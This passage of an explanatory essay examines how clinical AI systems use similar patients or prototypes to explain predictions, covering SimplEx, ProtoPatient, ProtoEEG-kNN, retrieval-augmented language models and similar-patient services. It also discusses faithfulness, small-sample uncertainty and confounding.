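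Deleting P and Q from the case base would not change the prediction, because the network's weights are already fixed. But every training patient contributed to those weights, and methods such as influence functions estimate how the prediction would have changed if a particular patient had been missing from the training data. An influential patient is a reason for the prediction in this different but legitimate sense, and need not resemble the index patient. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) also points out that it is unclear how to reconstruct a prediction from influence scores.

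### Rebuilding a patient from stored cases

Crabbé and colleagues' own method, SimplEx, does reconstruct the prediction, at least approximately. It takes the index patient's embedding *h* from the model's last hidden layer and looks for a weighted mix of stored patients' embeddings that comes as close to it as possible:

*ĥ* = Σ_c *w*_c *h*_c, where every *w*_c ≥ 0 and Σ_c *w*_c = 1

*r* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖

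The weights *w*_c are the explanation, and the residual *r* is the part of the embedding that the stored patients cannot account for.

The method requires the model's final step to be linear so that the same weights apply to the outputs. Suppose the mix is 60% patient A, 30% patient B and 10% patient C, and the model's scores for them are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The mixed score is 0.95, which equals the index patient's score if the residual is zero. In a classifier, this holds only before the model converts scores to probabilities. With the usual conversion, mixing the three patients' probabilities gives 67%, but a score of 0.95 corresponds to 72%.

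These are the model's scores for patients A, B and C, not their actual outcomes. A doctor who also knows the outcomes can check whether the model was right about the patients it rates as most similar to her own.

To test the method, Crabbé and colleagues trained a network to predict death from prostate cancer using an American registry of 240,486 patients. A corpus of 100 patients was enough to reproduce the network's embeddings and outputs for new patients almost exactly, and the quality levelled off once about five of them contributed. Plain averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate. They also got worse beyond a small number of neighbours, because every extra neighbour counts, while SimplEx can give an unhelpful patient a weight of zero.

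A large residual is also a reason to be careful with the prediction, because the patient is unlike those in the corpus. In a mix of 100 American patients and 100 British ones, who were generally older and at an earlier stage of disease, a large residual identified the British patients more reliably than the neighbour-based alternatives did. It did not identify them perfectly, since some patients in the two countries resemble each other.

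A good reconstruction can still mislead. In one example, the model misclassified a British patient. The American corpus explained the prediction with a reassuring mix of patients who had very similar features and whom the model had all classified correctly. For the same prediction, a British corpus gave the most weight to a patient the model had misclassified.

Crabbé and colleagues rightly present this freedom as an advantage, because a doctor can ask for an explanation in terms of patients she knows. But it is also a reason not to treat the retrieved patients as causes of the prediction. The model was trained only on American data, so the British patients could not have contributed to its prediction.

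The weights may not be unique either. In a one-dimensional embedding, for example, the index patient could be at 0.6 and the corpus patients at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Averaging the patients at 0.5 and 0.7 gives 0.6, and so does averaging those at 0.2 and 1.0. Both explanations have a residual of zero, but the first places her between two middling patients and the second between two extreme ones.

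### Making the comparison part of the prediction

Prototype networks predict from the index patient's distances to the prototypes, so the comparison is a step in the calculation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2019) introduced the best-known example, ProtoPNet, an image model that compares parts of a new image with learned parts of earlier ones.

Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, adapted the idea to hospital admission notes. Their model, ProtoPatient, predicts which of 1,266 diagnoses a patient will have at discharge. They used 48,745 notes from the Boston hospital, with 11 diagnoses per admission on average. The model works as follows:

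1. A language model that has already learned from medical papers converts each word or word fragment *j* of the note into a list of numbers. A further layer shortens this to 256 numbers, *g*ⱼ.
2. For each diagnosis *c*, the model scores how relevant each word is. It multiplies *g*ⱼ by a list of weights learned for that diagnosis, then rescales the results so that the scores *s*ⱼ add up to 1.
3. It takes a weighted average of the words, *v*_c = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ *g*ⱼ. The same note therefore has a different embedding for each diagnosis.
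4. It measures the Euclidean distance *d*_c from *v*_c to the prototype for that diagnosis, *u*_c.
5. It converts the distance to a score, 1 / (1 + exp(*d*_c)), which is higher for patients closer to the prototype.

Since a distance cannot be negative, the score as written never exceeds 0.5. It ranks patients and diagnoses, but it should not be read as a probability.

Step 2 uses separate attention for each diagnosis because an admission note usually describes several conditions. A single embedding for the whole note would tend to fall between many prototypes, and it could miss a rare diagnosis mentioned in one line. With separate attention, the distance to the sepsis prototype depends mainly on words relevant to sepsis.

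Each prototype starts as the average embedding of the training patients with a given diagnosis and is then adjusted during training, so it may not match any real patient. The model uses the prototype to calculate its prediction, and the program shows the nearest training patient only as an illustration. If the hospital deleted that patient from the display's case base, the screen would show someone else and the prediction would stay the same.

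The program also selects this patient without comparing them with the index patient. It shows the same prototypical pneumonia patient for everyone with a high pneumonia score, whether their illness is typical or unusual. Van Aken and colleagues acknowledge that one prototype per diagnosis is too few, because most diseases present in several ways.

Two doctors tried the system on 20 random patient letters. They found that the prototypical patient showed typical signs of the disease for 21 of the 23 principal diagnoses and was helpful in deciding on the diagnosis for 17. The unhelpful cases included very rare conditions and prototypical patients who differed strongly from the patient in the letter, as one would expect with a single prototype.

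The doctors also judged the words the model weighted most heavily, across all 203 diagnoses. They rated these words mostly relevant for 78 of the 88 correct predictions, but also for 50 of the 71 false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have been correct predictions, because hospitals don't always code common conditions. Even so, sensible-looking words are weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

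Van Aken and colleagues also tested faithfulness by masking the highlighted words step by step and measuring how fast performance fell. It should fall quickly if the model relied on those words. For sepsis, pneumonia and bleeding in the brain, it fell faster than when they masked words chosen by LIME and three other post hoc methods. However, they ran the post hoc methods on a different model, so some of the difference may come from how each model is affected by masked text. The test also covers only words, so it doesn't show whether the displayed patient influenced the prediction.

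### Replacing prototypes with neighbours

A model avoids showing merely illustrative patients if it uses real patients as its prototypes. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) makes this change in a system called ProtoEEG-kNN. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The system is designed to detect brief abnormal discharges that occur between seizures and help doctors diagnose epilepsy. Its inputs are one-second, 37-channel recordings. Eight specialists labelled each recording and disagreed on about 81% of them, so the label is the share who saw a discharge, such as 6/8.

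Tang and colleagues first train a prototype network. Its main purpose is to learn a good space in which to compare recordings. They then discard the learned prototypes and use all 12,411 training recordings instead. To compare a new recording *x* with a stored one *p*, the system adds up similarities over the channels *m*:

*S*(*x*, *p*) = Σ_m *w*_m(*x*) [*λ*₁ *s*(embedding) + *λ*₂ *s*(range) + *λ*₃ *s*(variance) + *λ*₄ *s*(frequencies)]

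The first term in the brackets compares learned embeddings. The other three compare properties that a specialist can read off or compute from the signal, such as the gap between its highest and lowest points. The channel weight *w*_m comes from passing one channel at a time through an existing detector, SpikeNet, with the others set to zero. A channel on which SpikeNet finds a likely discharge gets more weight.

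The prediction is the average label of the ten most similar recordings:

*ŷ* = (1/10) Σ *y*ⱼ

This passes the deletion test. If one of the ten neighbours is removed, the eleventh takes its place, and anyone can calculate how the prediction changes. For example, replacing a recording labelled 6/8 with one labelled 2/8 lowers the prediction by 0.05, and no single deletion can change it by more than 0.1. The neighbours are the reason for the prediction in an arithmetical sense, although all the training recordings shaped the space in which distance is measured.

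### Does this cost accuracy?

The models people can inspect didn't predict less well in these two studies, though designers often worry that they will. The first table gives van Aken and colleagues' results, in per cent, averaged over all diagnoses.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT (language model) | 83.5 | 13.4 |
| HAN (attention over words and sentences) | 83.4 | 13.6 |
| Prototypes without attention per diagnosis | 81.9 | 9.9 |
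| ProtoPatient | 86.9 | 21.2 |

PubMedBERT is the language model inside ProtoPatient, and here it was tested with an ordinary classifier on top. ProtoPatient's gain over PubMedBERT was largest for diagnoses with few training examples. ProtoPatient also scored higher on 1,118 notes from a second dataset, without further training (87.4 against 82.1).

Prototypes alone don't explain the improvement, since ProtoPatient did worse than the black-box models without separate attention for each diagnosis. PubMedBERT scored 84.7 when given the same attention and vectors of 256 numbers, so the prototypes seem to add about two points in that setting. With the language model's full vectors of 768 numbers, ProtoPatient scored 83.6, slightly below PubMedBERT with attention at 84.1.

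For the EEG system, *R*² measures how well the prediction matches the specialists' share of votes, and 1 would be perfect.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeNet | 77.12 | 0.844 | 0.429 |
| Neighbours in SpikeNet's retrained space | 77.16 | 0.805 | 0.341 |
| Learned prototypes | 80.24 | 0.866 | 0.207 |
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 81.15 | 0.876 | 0.529 |
| ProtoEEG-kNN without channel weights and readable features | 81.09 | 0.885 | 0.531 |

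Switching from prototypes to neighbours barely changed the accuracy but more than doubled *R*², probably because an average of ten vote shares can reflect how much specialists would disagree. Processing the whole test set still took only about six seconds, up from two. Tang and colleagues have not yet tested the system on patients from elsewhere.

Two successes don't establish a general rule, and the wider literature is less clear-cut. *Clinical prediction with localized modeling using similarity-based cohorts* (Cohen, McCall-Junkin and Brunson, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of what it calls localized models. Like Kim and Dubin's method, these fit a separate statistical model to the patients most similar to the index patient, so those patients determine the prediction. The review excluded nearest-neighbour prediction with a conventional similarity measure, but included several studies of methods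 that, like ProtoEEG-kNN, learn the similarity measure and then predict directly from the neighbours' outcomes.

The methods that most clearly outperformed their competitors combined localized modelling with another technique, often a learned similarity measure. Methods that changed only how they selected the group or what type of model they fitted to it did not consistently do better.

The larger problem is that most of the studies compared a new method with its own predecessor or a common alternative, so Cohen and colleagues could not tell how the advanced versions compare with one another. They ask researchers to include state-of-the-art models and to switch each component on and off separately. Most of the studies also claimed interpretability as an advantage, but none evaluated it.

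*Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* (2026) offers a diagnostic tool for identifying which patients need a model of their own, and applies it to people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. One model for everybody was adequate for most patients, but particular subgroups benefited from separate ones. If this is typical, average accuracy could easily hide the patients for whom similar cases make a difference.

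### The cases are visible, but the distance is not

People who build these models often call them inherently interpretable, which is true of how the models get from the neighbours to a prediction but less true of how they choose the neighbours. A neurologist using ProtoEEG-kNN can see the ten recordings and redo the average herself. But she can't see why those ten were the closest out of 12,411, because part of the distance comes from learned numbers with no clinical meaning.

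DAS-Net's forecast and its neighbour average use the same embedding and are about equally accurate. If the forecast is a black box, it seems odd to call the neighbour average transparent just because its last step is simple arithmetic.

The last row of the EEG table strengthens the objection. Removing the channel weights and readable features barely changed accuracy, but it changed which recordings the system matched, and Tang and colleagues judged the complete system's matches to be much closer. Two versions of a model can therefore predict about equally well while retrieving different patients as explanations, so high accuracy is not evidence that the neighbours are alike in ways a doctor would recognise.

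The natural response is to show what the cases have in common. ProtoPatient does this by matching phrases in a patient's note with phrases in the notes of prototypical patients. In one example, a cyclist hit a 35-year-old pedestrian from behind, and the man lost consciousness for six minutes. ProtoPatient matches "coma score 9" in his note with "with a gcs of 10" (the Glasgow Coma Scale), and several episodes of vomiting with multiple episodes of vomiting. A doctor can dispute each match, which she can't do if she sees only a distance between patients.

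ProtoPatient averages the weighted words into one embedding and measures one distance, rather than comparing phrases in pairs. The highlighted words do affect the prediction, but lining them up suggests a more detailed comparison than the model makes.

ProtoEEG-kNN marks the channels it weights most heavily, and a specialist can see part of the similarity directly in its range, variance and frequency terms. Training also penalises giving the embedding more weight than the least important of these readable terms. This keeps the embedding from dominating the similarity, but it still contributes a part that a specialist can't interpret. The channel weights are also unexplained, because they come from SpikeNet, a black-box model.

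SimplEx marks features in a more general way. For feature *i* of a stored patient *x*, it computes

*J*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ (∂*g*/∂*x*ᵢ) d*t*

Here *x*⁰ is a baseline patient and *g* is the part of the model that produces the embedding. The formula follows a straight line from the baseline to the stored patient and adds up how far feature *i* shifts the embedding along the way. A feature scores highly if it shifts the embedding in the direction of the index patient. Crabbé and colleagues tested these scores directly, though on images of handwritten digits rather than on patients, by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in the stored images. When they blacked out only a few pixels, this damaged the reconstruction more than blacking out pixels picked using a standard attribution method.

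A more ambitious approach is to build the prototypes from readable pieces. MEDIC, the model in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), learns cut-points that divide each measurement into ranges. For example, if two neighbouring ranges are centred on creatinine values of 1.0 and 2.0, the boundary between them is 1.5. The model then groups a few ranges into a "part", such as high blood pressure in an elderly patient, and each prototype is one such part from a real patient's record. A doctor can read both the prototype and the part of the new patient's record it is compared with in ordinary clinical terms.

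Yet even MEDIC converts the parts into embeddings before it measures the distance. For each prototype, it selects the closest part of the index patient's record. The two parts need not involve the same measurements, so a part about glucose could in principle match a prototype about blood pressure, though a doctor would notice such a mismatch. MEDIC also works on tables of single values, so it would need a way to describe change over time before it could compare patient trajectories.

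I think the fair conclusion is that markings make a match easier to question.

### When a language model reads the cases

Some recent systems retrieve the records of similar patients and add them to a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, often with reasons. These systems are hard to classify because the retrieved records are an input to the prediction, but nobody can say in advance how much they affect it.

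TRACER, which Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, predicts death or readmission within 15 days. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the patient's demographic data and a profile. The profile contains passages from clinical notes and chains of medical concepts that link one visit to the next. It also receives similar information about five other patients. TRACER picks these by the overlap between their diagnosis, procedure and drug codes and those from the index patient's two most recent visits:

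*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two patients have four codes each and share three, the union has five codes and the similarity is 0.6.

Jeon and colleagues removed each kind of evidence in turn. The table shows results on the older Boston data. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model identifies. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to the groups with and without the outcome.

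| Evidence | Death: macro F1 | Death: sensitivity | Readmission: macro F1 | Readmission: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.781 |
| No similar patients | 0.753 | 0.505 | 0.805 | 0.705 |
| No patient profile | 0.666 | 0.248 | 0.738 | 0.529 |
| Neither | 0.642 | 0.217 | 0.700 | 0.495 |

The similar patients do affect the predictions. The test data included about 100 deaths, and the model missed about 20 more of them without the five similar patients. The patient's own profile mattered more, which fits Jeon and colleagues' description of the similar patients as "auxiliary context". The similar patients also helped less when the profile was missing.

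It is less clear that the *similarity* of the patients matters. On the newer Boston data, Jeon and colleagues tried three ways of choosing patients, and macro F1 for death stayed between 0.879 and 0.883. This doesn't settle the question, because the three methods may have picked many of the same patients. They did not test five random patients, which would have helped. The instructions tell the model to predict survival unless there is overwhelming evidence of death, so seeing any few patients who died might make it more likely to predict death. Shafiq and colleagues did substitute random patients in their system, and performance fell slightly on average.

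Even if the retrieved cases help on average, a case the model cites may not have shaped that particular answer. TRACER instructs the model to compare the patient with similar ones, so the model will tend to write a comparison whether or not it affected the answer.

One of the published examples shows the problem. The patient is an 84-year-old woman, and the display summarises three of the similar patients:

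- An 83-year-old woman had heart failure and a urinary infection, then respiratory failure, and died.
- An 88-year-old man with the same two conditions received antibiotics and survived.
- An 85-year-old woman with the same two conditions received only diuretics and died.

In its reasoning, the model wrote that similar patients with persistently unstable circulation who needed invasive treatment, such as ventilation, were "overwhelmingly associated with poor outcomes". None of the three summaries mentions unstable circulation or invasive treatment. The two patients missing from the display might have had both, so the claim is not necessarily made up. But a doctor reading the screen could not confirm it, even though it sounds like a finding from the cases.

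*MED-COPILOT* describes an assistant that gives its language model clinical guidelines and similar patients' cases. It chooses the cases by a mixture of keyword matching and embedding similarity, from a set of 36,000 that were all rewritten in the same note format. Half come from intensive-care stays in Boston. Synthea, a program that simulates patients' medical histories, generated the other half.

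A synthetic case may usefully illustrate a disease, but it isn't evidence about what happens to real patients, because the simulator's rules determine its outcome. The shared format also removes differences in style that might have shown which cases were synthetic. The assistant attaches a source link to each item it retrieves, and a clinician would need to follow it before assuming that "a similar patient" was a real person.

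The designers tested the assistant on writing treatment plans for 1,000 intensive-care notes and on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and the clinical part of MMLU. ROUGE-L measures how much of the generated plan's wording matches the original.

| Evidence | Plans: ROUGE-L | MedQA (% correct) | MMLU clinical (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.144 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Similar patients | 0.159 | 85.1 | 91.4 |
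| Guidelines | 0.258 | 87.0 | 95.2 |
| Both | 0.291 | 91.2 | 97.1 |

On all three measures, similar patients helped less than guidelines did, but using both helped more than using guidelines alone. Part of the gain on treatment plans may come from style, since the test notes and half the case base come from the same hospital, and retrieved cases could help the model imitate how that hospital's doctors write. None of these tasks involves predicting a patient's risk, so the results are only weak evidence of how retrieved cases would affect such a prediction.

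The assistant also colours the most relevant concepts in a retrieved case yellow or red. The colours show how similar each concept is to the user's query, and the program can compute them without using the answer. A red "heart failure" therefore doesn't mean that heart failure in the earlier patient influenced the answer.

Users can, however, run the deletion test themselves by switching off the similar patients and asking again. One comparison isn't enough, because language models often give different answers to the same question. If the answers with and without the cases differ consistently over several runs, the cases probably matter. Replacing them with random patients would then show whether it matters which cases are used.

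## What can a clinician inspect, and what may they conclude from it?

In a mock consultation in Singapore, a doctor entered the details of a 40-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol into a web application. The man took two diabetes drugs, but his HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, was 10.0%, which is much too high. The application searched the records of a public clinic and listed the ten patients most like him, each with a coloured marker for the following five years. Green meant that the patient did well, orange that there were some complications or a worsening test result, and red that there were several complications. Six markers were green and four were orange or red, so the doctor could tell the man that four of the ten patients had complications or a worsening test result within five years.

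That sentence is easy to understand and, according to the records, true. The man might conclude from it that his own risk is 40%, which the ten records support weakly, or that he could lower his risk by doing what the six green patients did, which the records hardly support at all.

### Two displays

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, built the application from the records of 10,059 patients. Its prediction is simply the share of the ten neighbours who had a complication of the eyes, feet, kidneys or large blood vessels, so the patients on the screen really do produce the figure. The distance covers 69 variables from a single visit, including age, test results, drug doses and the years since each diagnosis. Three clinicians agreed on a weight from 1 to 10 for each variable:

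*d*(*A*, *B*) = √Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ)²

Fang and colleagues set the weights by hand partly to keep the method easy to explain. But the method squares each weight along with the difference it multiplies, so for the same rescaled difference, years with the disease (weight 10) count four times as much as age (weight 5). A doctor who saw only the list of weights would probably think they count twice as much.

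The doctor can also open one of the ten records as a timeline. In the mock consultation he chose Patient #10,845, who was 59 and had an HbA1c of 10.1%. This patient started insulin, later took a higher dose, brought their blood sugar under control and had no complications. Fang and colleagues suggest using this record to recommend insulin to the 40-year-old, or using one from a patient who did badly as a warning.

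This openness came with some loss of accuracy. The application's AUROC was 0.718, slightly above that of an ordinary regression model (0.695) but below that of a random forest (0.764), which combines many decision trees.

*CarePre* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2018) displays whole sequences of events. A neural network reads a patient's past diagnoses and treatments and estimates the risk of several diagnoses that the doctor has chosen, such as heart failure. The patient's history runs across the screen from left to right, with the predictions in a box at the end. To find similar patients, the program turns each event into a list of numbers and aligns the sequences by dynamic time warping. It then splits each similar patient's sequence in two. The part that best matches the index patient's history appears under that history, and later events appear under the prediction box, so the doctor can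 compare the predictions with what happened to similar patients.

A neighbour's first diagnosis of heart failure counts as shared history if it falls just before the cut, and as an outcome if it falls just after. In CarePre, a doctor can at least see which side it falls on, because the events stay on the screen.

Separate rows become unreadable when there are many neighbours, so CarePre can merge them into a flow diagram. Each block represents an event, its height shows how many patients had it, and lines lead to the events that followed. The doctor can select the patients who developed heart failure to highlight their paths. She can also change who counts as similar by selecting a range on a histogram of similarity or by asking for patients with particular events. Adjusting the group is useful for exploring, but a doctor who keeps doing it after seeing the outcomes can easily end up with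 a group that supports what she already believed.

### What the screen can show

Between them, these displays and some others offer a clinician six kinds of information.

| On the screen | What she can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' records | Whether the histories match in ways that matter medically | Whether better matches exist |
| Their outcomes | What happened, and when | Why it happened |
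| Their distances | Whether the tenth match is much worse than the first | What a given distance means medically |
| Shared and differing features | Which resemblances she would dispute | Whether the predictor used them |
| Spread of outcomes | Whether the neighbours agree | Whether a larger group would |
| The model's predictions for the neighbours | Whether it has failed on patients like this | Whether it is failing now |

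A doctor can read a neighbour's record closely and still not know whether that neighbour was the nearest. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that a person can't easily check this unless the whole set of stored cases is available. A rule that accepts any case within a fixed distance is easier to check, because it concerns only the two patients. Such a rule can also return no cases, whereas a search for the ten nearest neighbours always returns ten, even for an unusual patient. Fang and colleagues say that their model should flag such a patient as one to whom it does not apply.

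Marking shared features can mislead a clinician, because a shared feature can count against the prediction. For example, a model might predict that a child with a chest infection needs to stay in hospital, and the nearest neighbour, who did stay, might have had the same normal oxygen level. A reader might then take normal oxygen as a reason for admission, when it is a reason against it. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, credit McSherry with this observation. He proposed telling the user which features support the prediction and which oppose it, using a single statistical model of all the data to identify them. Nugent and Cunningham object that a feature may matter for some patients and not for others, so they estimate its effect for cases close to the patient in question, much as LIME does.

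An average can hide differences among the neighbours' outcomes, as it can among the disease scores of DAS-Net's neighbours. If half the neighbours did well and half did badly, a doctor would want to know what distinguished the two groups.

*Can surgeons trust AI?* (Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2025) recommends the last item in the table to surgeons, citing SimplEx, which makes this check possible. If the model was trained on the similar patients, it will usually be right about them more often than about new ones, so a fair comparison uses predictions from a version of the model that was not trained on them.

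### Choosing which patients to show

A less similar patient may be more convincing than the nearest one. Suppose a model predicts that a child with a temperature of 38.0 °C can safely go home. The nearest neighbour went home with the same temperature, and another child went home with 39.0 °C. The child with 39.0 °C seems to be stronger evidence for discharge, because doctors sent that child home despite a higher fever.

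Doyle and colleagues built a method on this reasoning in 2004. They argued that a case between the index patient and the decision boundary persuades better than the nearest case. The decision boundary is where the model's prediction changes, here from discharge to admission. According to *Even if Explanations* (2023), a survey of such methods, the program first finds the nearest neighbours and then ranks them again by "utility", which is higher for cases with more extreme values on chosen features. But Doyle and colleagues thought a case was less convincing if its values were so extreme that it lay very close to the boundary, because such a case is more likely to be an oddity among those with its outcome.

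*Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) shows sample output from a program that predicts whether a child with bronchiolitis, a viral chest infection in young children, needs admission. The program suggests admitting a baby, the index patient, whose breathing had not improved after treatment. It supports this with the case of an older baby whom doctors admitted even though that baby's breathing had improved. The text then lists differences that weaken the comparison. Before treatment, the index patient had more oxygen in the blood and no retractions (pulling-in of the chest when a child struggles to breathe), while the older baby had moderate retractions. The text also lists a lower heart rate after treatment for the index patient, but the table above it gives 129 for both babies. A reader can catch this discrepancy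 because the output includes both records.

The explanations included counter-arguments by design. Doyle writes in his thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, that even a suitable case is often not enough without text explaining what fits and what doesn't. In Walsh and colleagues' study, the clinicians who rated these cases agreed poorly on how useful they were.

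A case can be more convincing without being more informative. The program chooses it to support a prediction it has already made, so it will also find the most convincing available case for a wrong prediction. The argument also holds only if the earlier decision was right. Walsh and colleagues point out that free beds, the distance to the family's home and the reliability of the parents all affect whether doctors admit a child. The healthier baby may have stayed in hospital because she lived far away.

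Hou and Wang's filter favours one side more crudely, by showing only patients whose outcome matches the prediction. If one in ten patients like the index patient died, a program searching for three deaths will skip about 27 survivors. Reporting "three deaths among the 30 nearest patients" would leave a very different impression than showing the three deaths alone.

The simplest correction is to add the closest patient with the opposite outcome. Dasarathy called such a case the nearest unlike neighbour in a 1995 paper on estimating confidence in a decision, cited in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of explanation by example. If that patient is almost as close as the nearest supporting one, the prediction is probably borderline. If that patient is much further away, the doctor learns that no patient with the opposite outcome is close, which supporting cases alone could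 not show. Comparing the two patients also draws attention to their differences, though with only one patient on each side, those differences may be coincidental.

### How much can ten patients tell?

Four complications among ten neighbours give an estimate of 40%, but chance plays a large part in a group this small. A 95% interval gives the range of true risks that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a share *p* among *k* patients, one standard formula is

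[ *p* + *z*²/2*k* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*k*), with *z* = 1.96

| Neighbours with the outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |

In Fang and colleagues' data, 25.7% of all patients had a complication. That figure is well inside the interval for four out of ten, so the ten neighbours don't show that the 40-year-old is at higher risk than the clinic's average patient. Ten patients picked at random from the same clinic would include four or more with complications about 24% of the time. Ten green markers would not be very reassuring either, since they are compatible with a risk as high as 28%.

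Over the whole test set, the search ranked patients clearly better than chance, but its estimate for any one patient is coarse. With ten neighbours, the estimate can only be a multiple of 10%, and replacing one neighbour can change it by ten percentage points.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It is calculated as if the neighbours were a random sample of people with exactly the index patient's risk, but they are only the closest people in the dataset. Patient #10,845 was 19 years older than the man in the consultation. The distance measure ignored sex and race, and the clinic's data did not include diet or lifestyle. The interval does not allow for these differences, so the doctor has to judge their effect herself.

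Similar-patient estimates probably need as much scrutiny before deployment as other models. A doctor has no reason to tell a patient about ten strangers unless their outcomes bear on the patient's own future, and validation tests whether they do. Fang and colleagues argue that such estimates may need less scrutiny because they report "what actually happened to patients like yourself" and make no claim about what will happen to you. But describing those patients as "like yourself" implies that their outcomes help predict yours.

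### What the outcomes don't say about treatment

Patient #10,845 took insulin and stayed free of complications, but the patient's timeline can't show what would have happened without insulin. Looking at more patients doesn't necessarily help, because doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment often affect the outcome too, a problem statisticians call confounding.

In a hypothetical group of 100 neighbours, 40 started insulin. In this example, insulin lowers the risk of complications by ten percentage points in everyone, and doctors gave it mainly to patients with more severe diabetes.

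| Complications among | Started insulin | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patients with severe disease | 15 of 30 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| 60 patients with milder disease | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All 100 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

A screen that showed only the bottom row would make insulin look harmful. The error can also go the other way and make insulin look better than it is, because patients who accept injections and return to have the dose raised may look after themselves better in general.

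CarePre makes it easy to mistake a difference between patient groups for the effect of a treatment. One of its views is a grid with treatments in rows and diseases in columns. Each cell compares the average probability of the disease between similar patients who had the treatment and those who didn't, and a white background marks statistically significant differences. Jin and colleagues describe the view as showing that insulin injections "had a significant effect on reducing the risk of heart failure". But doctors had chosen to treat the two groups differently, so the injections may not explain the difference. A large grid will also contain some white cells by chance. With 20 treatments and five diseases, about five of the 100 cells would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no treatment were related to any disease.

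The doctor can also edit the index patient's record in CarePre. When a doctor deleted the diuretic furosemide from one record, the predicted risk of heart failure rose significantly. This is good evidence that the model uses furosemide in its calculation, but it isn't evidence that the drug would protect the patient, because the model learned from records in which doctors had decided who received it.

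Confounding affects plain risk estimates as well. If all ten neighbours survived a severe pneumonia, they may have survived because all ten were on ventilators. A doctor would then be wrong to conclude that the index patient is at low risk and can do without a ventilator. The neighbours' outcomes are a forecast for a patient who receives roughly the same care.

Matching on more information can reduce the problem if that information includes the reasons for treatment, which are often in the notes but missing from the coded data. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a project that searched the notes of patients with prostate or lung cancer for words that predicted both the treatment and the outcome. The researchers chose these cancers because randomised trials had already compared the treatments. Those trials gave them a benchmark because treatment was assigned by chance, so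 doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment did not affect the comparison.

*EHRs and RCTs*, an essay on the statistician Frank Harrell's website, attacks the idea that one can simply predict a patient's outcome under each treatment from hospital records and pick the best. It suggests dividing the work. A trial supplies the relative effect of the treatment, which often carries over to patients at quite different levels of risk, and the patient's own characteristics supply the starting risk. In the essay's example the hazard ratio is 0.8, meaning that at any moment the treated patients have 80% of the others' rate of events. The risk with treatment is then

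1 − (1 − *starting risk*)^0.8

Treatment lowers a patient's three-year risk from 40% to about 34%, or from 10% to about 8%. Similar patients could reasonably help estimate the starting risk, provided there are enough of them and they received the comparison treatment.

### Services that summarise similar patients

Some services use similar patients to inform treatment without explaining any model. Stanford ran one as a research project until August 2019. According to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*, a clinician sent in a question and received a report on "what happened to patients like mine", which described similar patients in the hospital's data, their treatments and their outcomes. One clinician asked what the final diagnosis tends to be in young patients with mononeuritis multiplex, a condition that damages several separate nerves. The service received 100 requests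 from 53 users and fulfilled 83. Ten of these directly informed a patient's care, and 52 guided further research.

Such services are meant to address a gap in the evidence. *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside*, which sets out a framework for them, notes that trials typically exclude patients with several illnesses, so guidelines may not apply to these patients. It also calls for research on when these quick studies give valid results. Ng, Kartoun and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics*, automate much of the process with a trained similarity model that selects a group for each patient and then compares the outcomes of past treatment choices.

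Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, now offers something similar at much greater scale. Its shared database covers 310 million patients and 2,336 hospitals, according to Epic's *Cosmos* page. A feature called Best Care Choices for My Patient shows doctors how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering. For very rare conditions, another feature called Look-Alikes connects doctors with colleagues elsewhere who may have treated someone with similar symptoms.

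These services offer the summary itself as evidence and make no prediction, so nobody needs to ask whether the displayed patients influenced one. Confounding matters more for them than for most model explanations, because doctors consult them to choose a treatment. A huge database solves the problem of small numbers but doesn't remove confounding. If the invented insulin table had 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the bottom row would still make insulin look harmful, with a very narrow interval around the wrong answer. The word "responded" suggests that the treatment caused the outcome. How far a doctor should believe that depends on how the service adjusts for the reasons behind each treatment, so she needs to be able to see how it does this.

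Look-Alikes avoids much of this by leading to a conversation with the other doctor, who can explain why she chose a treatment. A table of outcomes leaves out those reasons.

### The privacy of the patients on the screen

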